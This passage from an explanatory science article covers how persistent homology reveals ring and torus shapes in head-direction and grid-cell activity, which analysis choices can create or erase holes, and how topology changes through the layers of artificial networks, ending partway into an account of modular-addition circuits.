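| Grid cells and conjunctive cells from the same module | Three-dimensional torus | At least 120 conjunctive cells and 240 cells in total, with no more than about 1.5 grid cells per conjunctive cell |
| Grid cells from two modules | Four-dimensional torus | Lattice spacings a quarter of the original size, so that the path covers enough combinations of positions on the two tori |

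When grid cells greatly outnumbered head-direction cells, or the reverse, the barcode showed only the shape of the larger group. A clear torus therefore doesn't prove that the recorded cells represent position alone.

### Choices that create or erase a hole

Researchers usually process a recording heavily before computing its barcode. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) smoothed each cell's spikes over time, dropped moments when the rat was nearly still and kept the 15,000 most active vectors. They then reduced these vectors to six dimensions, kept 1,200 points from the densest neighbourhoods and replaced straight-line distance with a distance based on shared neighbourhoods. Each step has a good reason but can also change the barcode.

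The reduction to six dimensions used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most and discards the rest. Keeping too many components leaves noise in the data, and keeping too few can flatten the shape, as a ring seen edge-on looks like a line segment. Damrich and colleagues found that PCA handled the noisy circle about as well as effective resistance did, but only with the right number of components. Gardner and colleagues justified using six components partly on the grounds that later ones carried little information about position. They also reported that the torus was clearest with six, but this is a weaker reason because it uses the expected answer to choose the analysis.

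PCA plots can also show loops when the activity has no underlying circular structure. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's work on how PCA can mislead, and *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026) explains that signals with similar shapes but different delays can look like rotation. Suppose every neuron follows the same brief bump of activity f(t), and neuron i lags by a small delay δᵢ. Its activity is approximately f(t) − δᵢf′(t), so the population's activity stays near a plane with coordinates f and f′. Both are zero before and after the bump, and f′ is positive while the activity rises and negative while it falls. The activity therefore traces a loop that starts and ends at the origin, although no neuron oscillates and the population represents no circular variable. A warning sign of such "phantom oscillations", described in *From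 Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), is that each component is a wave with its own frequency and the slower waves account for more of the variance.

Smoothing over time averages out random spikes, but too much smoothing shrinks real holes. If an animal turns in a full circle every second and the analyst averages over several seconds, every heading gives nearly the same vector and the ring collapses towards its centre.

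Periods of low neural activity can fill a hole. In the three-neuron example, suppose the activity sometimes fades to silence at every heading. This multiplies all three rates by a factor that falls from 1 to 0, turning the ring into a cone with its tip at (0, 0, 0). A cone is topologically a disc, so it has no hole. Discarding the least active vectors removes the tip and restores the hole. This is reasonable, but the hole then describes only the active states.

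Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, scored how closely a barcode matches that of an ideal torus, from 0 to 1. In real grid-cell data, the match was much worse when they took 15,000 moments at random instead of the most active ones. In simulated cells that fired independently, without a shared rhythm, random moments worked better, because the most active moments were mainly ones in which many cells happened to fire more than usual.

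The choice of cells also affects the score. For one module, the loop part was 0.75 when di Sarra and colleagues included only cells without directional tuning, and 0.23 when they added the module's direction-tuned grid cells.

Uneven sampling can also create a hole. A rat that runs only along the walls of a box will produce a ring of vectors, even if its brain represents the whole floor as a filled sheet. If the rat sometimes crosses the middle, keeping only the densest regions may remove the vectors from those crossings and produce the same ring. Thinning the cloud by repeatedly choosing the point farthest from those already chosen avoids this problem but tends to keep outliers.

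### Comparison with shuffled data

To decide how long a bar must be to count, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's activity in time by a random amount, wrapping the end of the recording around to the beginning. They then repeated all the processing and computed a new barcode. They did this 1,000 times and took the longest bar in each dimension as the threshold for that dimension. When the rats foraged in an open box, the bars expected for a torus exceeded these thresholds in all six modules.

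*CANNs* (2026), a paper on software for such analyses, explains that the shifts preserve each neuron's distribution of firing rates and its pattern over time but destroy the coordination between neurons. The test can therefore rule out the possibility that the same processing would produce equally long bars from unrelated neurons with the same individual behaviour. The number of shuffles limits the strength of the result, because the smallest possible p-value with S shuffles is 1/(S + 1), which is about 0.02 for 50 shuffles and 0.001 for 1,000.

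Passing the shuffle test shows that the neurons are coordinated, but the coordination need not come from a circular variable. Neurons that follow one shared bump with different delays are also coordinated. The test also doesn't rule out the false cavities that the Vietoris–Rips complex can produce from a real ring. A barcode can pass without clearly matching the expected shape. Di Sarra and colleagues found several loop bars and several cavity bars of similar length in one of the six modules, although its barcode had passed. Gardner and colleagues themselves call the threshold a heuristic.

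When each vector in the point cloud is the average activity at one location, the analyst can instead shuffle each neuron's map of average firing rates across the locations the animal visited. This breaks the coordination between neurons but also makes every map jagged, so the real data may differ from the shuffled data in the test simply because real maps are smooth.

The software in *CANNs* can rank cells by how grid-like they are, try subsets of different sizes and compare the resulting barcodes. If an analyst then picks the subset with the clearest torus, the analyst must repeat the search on each shuffle, or the comparison will favour the real data.

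*On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) proposes a test that needs no shuffling. It divides the scale at which a hole closes by the scale at which it appears, so the ratio stays the same if the whole cloud is enlarged. For random clouds, these ratios appear to follow the same distribution wherever the points come from. According to *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026), this suggests a test with no parameters to set. The test would still miss the noisy circle in 1,000 dimensions, because its bar runs from 4.5 to 4.8, a ratio of only about 1.07. The distribution also may not apply to smoothed recordings, because their successive vectors are not independent random points.

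### What to check in a claim

A reader can look for the following evidence that a reported shape is real:

- The hole survives moderate changes in the smoothing, the number of components, the activity threshold and the choice of cells.
- Simulated data with the same number of cells, amount of noise and path of the animal give the reported barcode when the shape is present, and a different one when it is absent. This matters just as much for a claim that there is no hole, since 30 noisy grid cells may be too few to reveal a torus.
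- The shuffles repeat the whole analysis, and the researchers say what the shuffles preserve.
- The researchers have traced the loop through the data, and position along it follows something they measured separately, such as the animal's heading.
- Coordinates fitted to one recording also work on another recording of the same cells.
- A claim about a particular surface rests on more than Betti numbers. A sphere with two loops attached has the same numbers as a torus, (1, 2, 1), and a stricter test in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (2025) confirmed a torus in only 17 of the 27 data sets from Gardner and colleagues.

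## Which shapes have been found in the brain's maps of direction and place?

The clearest examples come from two kinds of neuron that help rats and mice navigate. Head-direction cells signal which way the animal's head points, and their activity forms a ring. Grid cells signal the animal's position, and their activity forms a torus. Theorists had predicted both shapes before anyone could record enough cells at once to look for them.

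### The head-direction ring

The preferred directions of head-direction cells cover the whole circle, so the cells' activity should form a ring for the same reason as in the three-neuron example.

Theorists in the 1990s had another reason to expect a ring. An animal that turns in the dark still keeps track of its heading, so the network must be able to maintain a heading without landmarks. In their models, cells with similar preferred directions excite each other and inhibit the rest. Activity then settles into a bump, a single group of similarly tuned cells that fire together. The bump can stay at any heading, so the possible bumps form a ring-shaped continuous attractor, an unbroken set of states towards which activity settles.

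*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes the simplest models, in which two further populations of cells move the bump. Both respond to heading and turning together, one to left turns and the other to right turns. Each of their cells takes input from a head-direction cell and sends its output to that cell's neighbour on one side. During a right turn, the right-turn population is more active and pushes the bump to the right.

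When an animal can sense its heading, the cells' tuning would produce a ring with or without an attractor. The attractor models also predict a ring when the animal can't sense its heading, such as during sleep.

*Decoding of neural data using cohomological learning* (2017) reported the ring first in awake mice, which were moving freely in a box. The analysis found one circular feature without using data on the mice's behaviour, and the angle decoded from that feature closely followed the direction of the mouse's head. Gardner and colleagues note that a few dozen cells are enough for such a result. In the mouse thalamus, a deep brain structure that contains head-direction cells, the decoded angle can predict the cells' firing better than the measured heading does. The ring therefore seems to show the heading that the brain has computed, including its errors.

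During rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the activity of these thalamic cells stays on almost the same ring, but its position on the ring drifts at random. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* applies a similar analysis to the postsubiculum, a cortical area with many head-direction cells. In waking mice, tuning curves computed from angles on the ring matched those computed from the real heading, both for head-direction cells and for nearby inhibitory cells. In REM sleep, the researchers read a "virtual" heading from the ring.

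During slow-wave sleep, the overall activity of the thalamic cells rises and falls, so their activity vectors form a cone whose rim is the waking ring. The cone has no hole, like the shape that the three neurons produced when their activity faded to silence. In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024) nevertheless recovered a circle from slow-wave sleep in both the thalamus and the postsubiculum, where earlier analyses had failed. They thinned the data according to its spread and density before computing the barcode. The results are compatible because discarding some of the vectors can reopen the hole.

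Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, argue that researchers can now rigorously claim that the brain builds and uses attractor networks. The fruit fly's heading cells provide further evidence, with a bump of activity that shifts smoothly as the fly turns. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a 2026 review, adds that the bump may follow only partly, jump or become unstable when experimenters make visual motion disagree with the fly's own movement.

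### From a lattice to a torus

Grid cells lie in and around the medial entorhinal cortex, which exchanges signals with the hippocampus. The cells of a module share one triangular lattice, so if the animal moves exactly one lattice step, each cell in the module fires at the same rate as before.

All the positions that a module can distinguish therefore fit into one tile of the lattice, a rhombus with a 60-degree angle. An animal that leaves the tile through one side enters an identical tile through the opposite side. Gluing each pair of opposite sides together gives a torus.

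One module that Gardner and colleagues recorded had a spacing of about 61 centimetres. Its tile has an area of 61² × sin 60° ≈ 3,200 square centimetres, so the rats' box, 1.5 metres on a side, holds about seven tiles. Each point on the torus therefore corresponds to about seven places in the box, and the module's activity alone does not determine which of them the rat is in.

The two axes of this torus meet at 60 degrees, so researchers call it a twisted torus. Cells with a square lattice would give a torus whose axes meet at 90 degrees. The two tori are homeomorphic, so they differ only in their geometry.

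### What the recordings showed

Gardner and colleagues recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats using silicon probes with many recording sites. They grouped cells whose firing maps repeated in similar ways and found six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. For the main analysis, they left out grid cells that were also tuned to head direction.

While the rats foraged in the box, all six modules showed the four long bars of a torus, and these were longer than the bars from any of the 1,000 shuffles. The axes of the angles decoded from the two loops met at 60 degrees, as they do in a triangular lattice.

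Each cell tended to fire in a single patch of the torus, even though it fired at several places in the box. In five of the six modules, a statistical model predicted the cells' firing better from position on the torus than from position in the box.

The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the firing maps of individual cells lost their strict regularity but the torus remained. Gardner and colleagues mapped each cell's firing onto the torus in both settings, and the two maps had an average correlation of 0.79, against 0.01 for shuffled data. The centre of a cell's patch shifted by 31.5 degrees on average, against about 136 degrees for shuffled data. When they used the coordinates from one setting for both, the correlation rose to 0.95 and the shift fell to 16 degrees, so fitting the coordinates separately had probably caused much of the difference between the maps.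 The irregular firing on the track therefore seems to come from how positions map onto the torus, rather than from a change in the torus itself.

The torus also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In those modules, the maps correlated with those from the box at 0.80 in REM sleep and 0.83 in slow-wave sleep, again compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

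One module had no torus in either kind of sleep, perhaps because the recording included only 72 of its cells. Another lacked one only in slow-wave sleep. Gardner and colleagues then divided that second module's cells by their firing patterns and found a torus in the 69 that fire in rapid bursts. They looked for this subgroup only after finding no torus in the full set, which makes the result weaker, but bursting cells also had the strongest tuning to the torus in the other modules.

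The stricter test in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* uses an operation called the cup product to check whether the two loops belong to the same surface as the cavity. They do on a torus, where the loops cross and together determine the surface that encloses the cavity, but not on a sphere with two loops attached. Ten data sets failed, seven of them from sleep. Only five of the twelve sleep data sets passed, compared with nine when Gardner and colleagues counted long bars. In two failures from waking rats, the cavity appeared only after the longer loop had been filled, so the cavity and that loop never existed at the same scale.

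The torus may have been present even where the researchers didn't detect it. They suggest that they may have missed it because of too few cells, a mixture of cell types, or too much thinning of the data, which they reduced to 500 points. But the evidence for a torus is weakest in sleep, the state that matters most for determining what produces the torus.

### Attractor or feedforward input?

A continuous attractor can produce the torus much as it produces the ring. The cells are arranged on an imaginary sheet by the offsets of their lattices, and their connections sustain a bump of activity that the animal's movement shifts across the sheet. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes such a network, which receives only velocity and heading, keeps an accurate estimate of position and reproduces grid-like firing. In a feedforward model,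 by contrast, each grid cell gets its lattice from inputs that already carry spatial information, such as those from place cells.

Either mechanism produces a torus while the animal explores, because cells that share a lattice must repeat their activity from tile to tile. A torus recorded in the box is therefore poor evidence for an attractor. Gardner and colleagues base their argument on conditions in which the inputs change. Place cells that fire together in one environment may not do so in another or in sleep, so a pattern inherited from them should break up. The torus persisted, as it should if the module's own connections maintain it. Gardner and colleagues conclude that these connections keep the activity on the torus, but they don't rule out a contribution from feedforward inputs.

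Hermansen and colleagues found more tori that didn't depend on exploring a two-dimensional space when they reanalysed recordings of mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed, some in virtual reality or darkness. They first grouped cells by how their activity correlated over time, without using the animal's position. A mouse on the wheel can only run forwards or backwards, yet the activity covered a torus. This is possible because a straight path at an angle to the lattice enters each new tile at a different point, so it gradually winds over the whole torus. Each cell's patch stayed in almost the same place when the mouse moved from the wheel to an open box.

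In virtual reality, the track's position relative to the torus was less stable. It sometimes drifted, and it shifted when experimenters reduced the contrast of visual cues or changed how far the virtual scene moved with each turn of the wheel. The cells' positions relative to one another stayed fixed during these changes. An attractor that combines self-motion with visual cues would behave this way.

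Hermansen and colleagues also analysed a group of 75 grid cells with head-direction tuning from one of Gardner's rats. They found three loops, one for heading and two for position, as expected for a three-dimensional torus.

The types of cells and their connections also provide evidence for an attractor, independent of the shape of the activity. The models require cells that respond to both position and direction of movement and that send their output to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction. Dorrell and Whittington report that such cells exist and that connections estimated from spike timing match the shifted pattern.

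### A torus without an attractor

Di Sarra and colleagues tested how the torus depends on spike timing. They shifted every spike in the recordings by a random amount and measured how closely the barcode still matched that of a torus. Typical shifts of up to about 100 milliseconds had little effect. The torus broke down at typical shifts of 103 to 484 milliseconds, depending on the module, although the cells' firing maps in the box remained almost as hexagonal as before.

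The rats moved at about 15 centimetres per second, so a shift of 300 milliseconds displaces a spike by less than 5 centimetres. The maps survive because this is small compared with the lattice spacing of roughly 60 to 120 centimetres. But the shift scrambles which cells fire at the same moment, and the activity vectors depend on that.

These critical times are close to the periods of two brain rhythms, theta at about 125 milliseconds and eta at about 250. Di Sarra and colleagues therefore simulated 75 grid cells that had fixed lattices and no connections to each other. When a rhythm raised and lowered all the firing rates together, the simulated barcodes resembled the real ones. Without the rhythm, the barcodes were less like those of a torus and varied more between runs, and the cavity usually appeared just as the loops closed.

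Di Sarra and colleagues conclude that oscillations and spatially periodic firing are enough to produce the torus, which they think fits feedforward models better than attractors that integrate movement. This makes the torus found in the box weaker evidence for an attractor, but they didn't analyse the recordings from the wheel track or from sleep. Four modules still had a torus during slow-wave sleep, which Gardner and colleagues identified partly by its weak theta rhythm, so a strong theta rhythm can't be necessary. A slower rhythm might also produce the torus, since many frequencies did in the simulations.

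The simulations also show that a toroidal barcode provides little information about the lattice. With the rhythm present, the torus still appeared when the researchers moved the firing locations by up to 10–15% of the spacing. A square lattice also produced barcodes like those from real data.

### A torus from a ring of connections

Even if an attractor maintains the torus, its connections need not form a torus. In *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024) simulated 100 grid cells with input from 225 place-like cells. The connection from a place-like cell to a grid cell strengthened whenever both were active together. Under the model's inhibition and fatigue, this learning gave each grid cell a roughly hexagonal firing pattern. The researchers kept the connections among the grid cells fixed and compared several arrangements of them, running each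 100 times.

When the grid cells were not connected, their lattices didn't line up and the activity formed a sheet with an edge. When each cell excited its neighbours on an imaginary torus, the lattices aligned and the activity had the Betti numbers of a torus in 76 runs. Connecting the cells in a ring worked just as well, giving the same Betti numbers in 82 runs. Connecting them in a line also produced a torus.

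Besides counting holes, Benas and colleagues examined the neighbourhood of each activity vector and found that, in more than 90% of cases, it was two-dimensional and had no edge or crossing. A sphere with loops attached would have failed the check for crossings. They also compared barcodes computed in two kinds of arithmetic. These barcodes differ for a non-orientable surface such as the Klein bottle, but here they were almost identical. The activity therefore lay on a closed, orientable surface, for which the Betti numbers are a complete invariant.

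One can still recover the shape of the connections by treating each neuron as a point, with its firing rates across the box as coordinates. For the ring of connections, 86% of runs gave the Betti numbers of a circle. For the line, 97% gave those of a single piece without holes. For the torus, most runs showed two loops, but only 27 also showed the cavity, probably because 100 neurons are too few points. The same data can therefore provide evidence about both the shape of a network's activity and the shape of its wiring, which are different objects.

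This model explains the torus in sleep less well. Its ring of connections allows a one-dimensional family of bumps, which spatial input during learning spreads over two dimensions. It isn't clear that a torus would remain without that input. Benas and colleagues point to an experiment in which mice ran on a wheel in darkness and their entorhinal activity went through slow cycles, forming a ring. But Hermansen and colleagues found tori in the dark.

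### Artificial networks trained to navigate

In the models described so far, researchers choose the connections or the lattices. They can also train an artificial network to navigate and see whether grid cells develop. They usually use a recurrent network, in which the activity at each step helps determine the activity at the next. The network receives a series of movements and learns to output the resulting position, a task called path integration.

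The results depend on what the network is trained to output and on how its activity is limited. Dorrell and Whittington review the main cases. Cueva and Wei trained networks to output two coordinates and found grid-like units, but the lattices were often square. Banino and colleagues found somewhat grid-like units in a larger network, though critics argue that smoothed random noise looks just as grid-like. Sorscher and colleagues trained a network to match the activity of simulated place cells and obtained one module of hexagonal grid cells with aligned axes.

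The dispute is mainly about those targets. Each simulated place cell had a central bump of activity surrounded by a dip, which Sorscher and colleagues produced by subtracting a wide Gaussian curve from a narrow one. The subtraction favours patterns of a particular size. A Gaussian of width σ contains waves of wavenumber k (2π divided by the wavelength) with strength exp(−σ²k²/2), which is greatest at k = 0, so no repeating pattern stands out. Subtracting a Gaussian that is twice as wide and has the same total gives

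exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²),

which is zero at k = 0 and greatest at k ≈ 0.96/σ, a wavelength of about 6.5σ. If σ is 10 centimetres, the targets favour waves about 65 centimetres long. A network with limited capacity represents these waves first, and the requirement that firing rates can't be negative favours combining them into a hexagonal lattice.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argue that the designers in effect built in the grid cells by choosing the targets. Across many settings, their networks almost always learned to path-integrate but almost never developed grid-like units unless the targets were chosen and tuned to produce them. A follow-up by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, concludes that biological grid cells probably have a different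 origin.

Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the need for tuning a fatal objection, since the brain could use the right settings. They consider the shape of the targets a more serious problem, because a plain Gaussian fits real place cells better, and many targets that are more realistic produce no grid cells.

They also report that the same targets produce hexagonal cells even without path integration, but the lattices then fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. Adding path integration aligns them. When all cells share a lattice, a given movement always shifts activity from one cell to the same other cell, wherever the animal is, so the network needs only one rule for each movement. The torus also requires this alignment. The hexagons in Sorscher's networks therefore came largely from the choice of targets, while the shared lattice, and with it the torus,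 came from path integration.

Later networks developed grid cells without place-cell targets. Schaeffer and colleagues trained one to keep different positions distinguishable and preserve short distances, using a separate set of connection weights for each movement. It developed several modules of grid cells, with the grid axes aligned within each module. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells emerge reliably from the combination of path integration, an accurate code for position, and biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates, although the exact conditions are still unclear.

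*The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) takes the opposite approach and starts from the shape. The researchers constrained a network's output to a torus and confirmed with persistent homology that it lay on one. They then varied the torus's geometry and the scale at which positions mapped onto it. The topology stayed the same, but hexagonal firing patterns with similar spacing and orientation appeared in only some settings.

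Trained networks may also update their estimate of position differently from the brain. Schøyen and colleagues and Pettersen and colleagues found that standard recurrent networks could path-integrate without their grid cells. Band cells, which fire in parallel stripes across the environment, seemed to do the path integration. Chu and colleagues explain that these networks split the task into two one-dimensional problems and solve each with a ring attractor. Two independent positions on rings define a point on a torus, so such a network can have the same Betti numbers as a grid-cell module while using a different mechanism. No one has yet reported a trained network that uses the brain's apparent method, in which cells tuned to both position and direction move the bump of activity.

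## Which shapes form in small networks with a known task?

Small artificial networks allow a stricter test of these ideas than brains do. Researchers choose the task, record every neuron without noise and read the weights, so they can sometimes derive the shape of the activity from a formula and check whether a barcode matches it.

### How a layer can change a shape

A typical layer turns an activity vector x into σ(Wx + b). The matrix W contains the connection weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is an activation function that acts on each neuron separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

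Such a layer is continuous, so it can't tear a shape. If it is also injective, meaning that it sends different points to different places, it can't glue parts of the shape together either. It is then a homeomorphism from any compact shape (one that is bounded and contains its own edges) to its image. This can fail for shapes that aren't compact. For example, a line segment with one end missing can wrap into a closed ring without any two points meeting.

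A layer can therefore change the topology of a compact shape only by sending different points to the same place. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a linear map plus a constant within each one. Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, proves that such a network can merge points either by flattening a region into fewer dimensions or by mapping two regions to overlapping places.

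The ring of headings from the three-neuron example shows how much depends on the constants. Suppose a ReLU layer subtracts a threshold from each of the three rates.

- With a threshold of 5, each neuron stays active within 120 degrees of its preferred direction. Every heading still has its own vector, and the ring remains a ring.
- With a threshold of 10, the loop survives, but headings of −20 and 20 degrees now give the same vector, because only the first neuron is active at both.
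- With a threshold of 15, no two neurons are ever active together. As the animal turns from −60 to 60 degrees, the first neuron's activity rises from 0 to 5 and then retraces its path to 0. The other two do the same, so the ring becomes three spokes that meet at (0, 0, 0), and the loop is gone.

In the middle case the layer has lost information about heading, yet the Betti numbers are still those of a circle.

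Suppose a network must separate two classes that lie on circles with the same centre and radii of 1 and 2. No homeomorphism of the plane can move the circles to opposite sides of a straight line, because the inner circle stays inside the outer one. *Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) describes two ways around this. A network can fold the plane with the map (x, y) → (|x|, |y|), which turns each circle into a quarter circle, or it can use extra dimensions.

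A network can make two classes easy to separate without removing a hole from either. Four neurons are enough when the classes are circles of radius 1 and 2 centred on the origin. The neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). The first minus the second is x, and the third minus the fourth is y, so the layer is injective and both circles remain loops. The sum of all four is |x| + |y|, which lies between 1 and 1.41 on the inner circle and between 2 and 2.83 on the outer one, so a single threshold on this sum separates the classes.

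### Do networks classify by removing holes?

Naitzat and colleagues proposed that trained networks work by simplifying topology. They built three data sets, each with two entangled classes. In the first, nine discs sit in the nine holes of a larger disc. The second contains nine pairs of interlocked solid rings. The third contains nine balls, each inside a sphere that is inside a larger sphere. They trained at least 30 networks of each design until each network classified every training point correctly, and estimated the Betti numbers of one class after each layer.

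They measured distance by counting steps through a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. For the discs, they used 14 neighbours and joined points at most two steps apart, because these settings gave the correct Betti numbers for the input. They kept these settings for every layer.

The Betti numbers fell through the layers, nearly always until they matched those of a single piece without holes. They fell fastest with ReLU, more slowly with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero, and slowest with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. A bottleneck of three neurons forced large drops, and in shallow networks most of the reduction happened in the last layers. The loops of the interlocked rings lasted longest.

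Naitzat and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, including MNIST handwritten digits. The table gives the sum of the first three Betti numbers for images of the digit 0 in ten-layer networks.

| Activation function | Scale | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 106 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 182 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
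| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 356 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 4 |

The result depends heavily on the scale. At 2.5, the tanh network makes the shape more complicated before simplifying it. At 3.5, the sum is already 1 for the input, so the shape can't get any simpler.

Naitzat and colleagues explain the differences by noting that ReLU is not injective, whereas tanh is a homeomorphism onto its range and can change topology only through rounding errors. But leaky ReLU is also a homeomorphism, and it reduced the Betti numbers much faster than tanh did. Most of the hidden layers in the simulated experiments also had as many inputs as outputs, which makes their weight matrices square and almost always invertible. In exact arithmetic, such a layer with tanh or leaky ReLU can't remove any holes. The measured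 drops must therefore come largely from changes in geometry. If a layer squeezes two discs close together, their points become nearest neighbours and the method counts the discs as one piece, even though they don't touch.

Beshkov tested this with a method that doesn't use distances. It finds points that a ReLU network maps to exactly the same vector, glues them together in the input, and counts the holes in the result. He reran the three experiments with 7,500 to 8,000 points each. With persistent homology, the Betti numbers again fell rapidly, but with exact gluing they fell much more gradually in all three data sets. In another network, trained to separate nested spheres, gluing occurred only in the last layer, where 25 neurons feed into 2.

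His method can also make errors. It examines only regions that contain data, so it can miss some gluing, and it can wrongly count a match with a point that lies in such a region but not on the true shape. It also requires knowing the input's topology and becomes very slow for large networks. Still, the simplest reading of the two studies is that networks bring the parts of a class closer together early, and that exact merging happens much later, if at all.

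Other researchers have changed the measure or the network. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes how Wheeler and colleagues replaced Betti numbers at one scale with a measure computed from the whole barcode. Shahidullah (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, trained small networks to recognize points on a twisted torus. The torus's features seemed to last longer with tanh than with ReLU, but he considers the experiment inconclusive.

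Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, used the nine discs to study networks that can also run backwards and reconstruct an input from its label. These networks repeatedly adjust their activity to reduce the mismatch between neighbouring layers. On average, the discs merged 3.6 layers later than in ordinary networks of the same size. Designs that merged the discs later reconstructed inputs more accurately, with a correlation of −0.58 between the depth of merging and the error. Shaw and colleagues used the same kind of graph distance at a fixed scale, so "merging" may again mean only that the discs moved close together. Reconstruction may depend on closeness rather than gluing, because a network can easily confuse nearby points even if it has not glued them.

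### Circles among convolutional filters

Topology can describe a network's weights as well as its activity. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, so it can be treated as a point in nine-dimensional space, and a collection of filters as a point cloud.

Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, trained 100 networks on MNIST and collected 6,400 first-layer filters. They normalised the filters to remove differences in average and size, and kept the 30% in the densest neighbourhoods. The barcode had one long loop bar. A Mapper graph showed that the loop consisted of edge detectors, which are filters that respond to a change from dark to light. The direction of that change turns steadily around the loop, which they call the primary circle.

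The primary circle also appeared in networks trained on colour photographs and in VGG16, a much larger network with 13 convolutional layers, where it was the dominant structure in layers 2 to 12. VGG16's first layer had too few filters for the analysis, and its last convolutional layer had a different dominant circle. In fully trained networks for greyscale photographs, however, the first-layer filters formed separate clusters, and the primary circle appeared in the second layer instead.

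The explanation lies in the images. *From Loops to Klein Bottles* describes earlier work by Carlsson and others on 3 × 3 patches of natural photographs, which found that the most common high-contrast patches lie around a Klein bottle. A simple formula shows where that surface comes from. Suppose the brightness of a patch varies only along a direction θ, and let u be the position along that direction, measured from the centre. Take patches of the form

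cos φ · u + sin φ · (u² − c),

where c is a constant that makes the average brightness zero. When φ is 0 degrees the patch is an edge, and when φ is 90 degrees it is a dark line between two bright sides. Turning θ by 180 degrees changes u to −u, which reverses the first term and leaves the second alone. Replacing φ with 180° − φ has the same effect. The patches at θ = 180 degrees are therefore the same as those at θ = 0, but with φ running in the opposite direction. Gluing the two ends of a cylinder with one end reversed gives a Klein bottle.

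The primary circle consists of the edges, with φ fixed at 0 and θ going all the way round. The two secondary circles have θ fixed, one at vertical and the other at horizontal, while φ varies. Each crosses the primary circle twice, and they don't cross each other. The three circles have four crossing points joined by eight arcs, so β₁ = 8 − 4 + 1 = 5. Gabrielsson and Carlsson found this three-circle pattern once, among 11,520 first-layer filters from networks trained on colour photographs, after they relaxed the density threshold.

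A filter responds most strongly to patches that resemble it. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026) argues that if common patches have a certain structure, the filters that learn to detect them should have a matching one. The circle is therefore good evidence about natural images and what filters learn from them, but it reveals little about how a network combines its filters to recognize what an image shows.

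Nobody has shown that the filters cover the whole Klein bottle rather than a few circles on it. Naitzat and colleagues say that even the claim about image patches is still disputed. A Klein bottle is also easy to misidentify, because its Betti numbers match a circle's with real coefficients and a torus's in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. An analyst has to compute both sets of Betti numbers to tell it apart from them.

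Deeper layers of VGG16 also contain filters that don't fit the Klein bottle, such as the bull's eye and the pair of crossing lines that *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes in layer 5. The shape can also change during training. For colour photographs, the primary circle appeared in the first layer after 300 training steps, broke up by 500 and returned by 1,500. In small networks, *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025) found that the set of neurons keeps its topology when the learning rate is small but can lose it when large.

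Some researchers build the shape into the network before training. *Topological Deep Learning* (2021) uses layers whose fixed filters come from the circle or the full Klein bottle. In *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning*, Carlsson and Gabrielsson (2018) report that such geometric methods made networks trained on MNIST significantly more accurate at reading house numbers, though their accuracy was still not acceptable.

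### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition works like addition on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. A network for this task receives two numbers a and b from 0 to n − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. Researchers often use n = 59. The topology of the task is known in advance. The numbers form a cycle, pairs of numbers form a torus with one circle for a and one for b, and addition maps this torus to a circle.

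Networks usually learn to represent the numbers as points on a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found this and contrasts it with neural collapse, a pattern common in trained classifiers. Under neural collapse, the vectors for each answer converge to a single point, and these points spread out evenly. With 59 answers, that would take 58 dimensions, while a circle takes two.

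The number a lies on the circle at the angle θₐ = 2πfa/n, where f is a whole number called the frequency. If n is 59 and f is 17, adding 1 to a moves the point 17/59 of a turn. A network normally learns several frequencies, each with its own group of neurons.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways of using such circles. In the Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, the network adds the two angles using the identities

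cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b,

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b.

The result is again a point on the circle. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. These identities require the network to multiply its inputs. A transformer can do this with attention, which uses some inputs to set how much weight others get.

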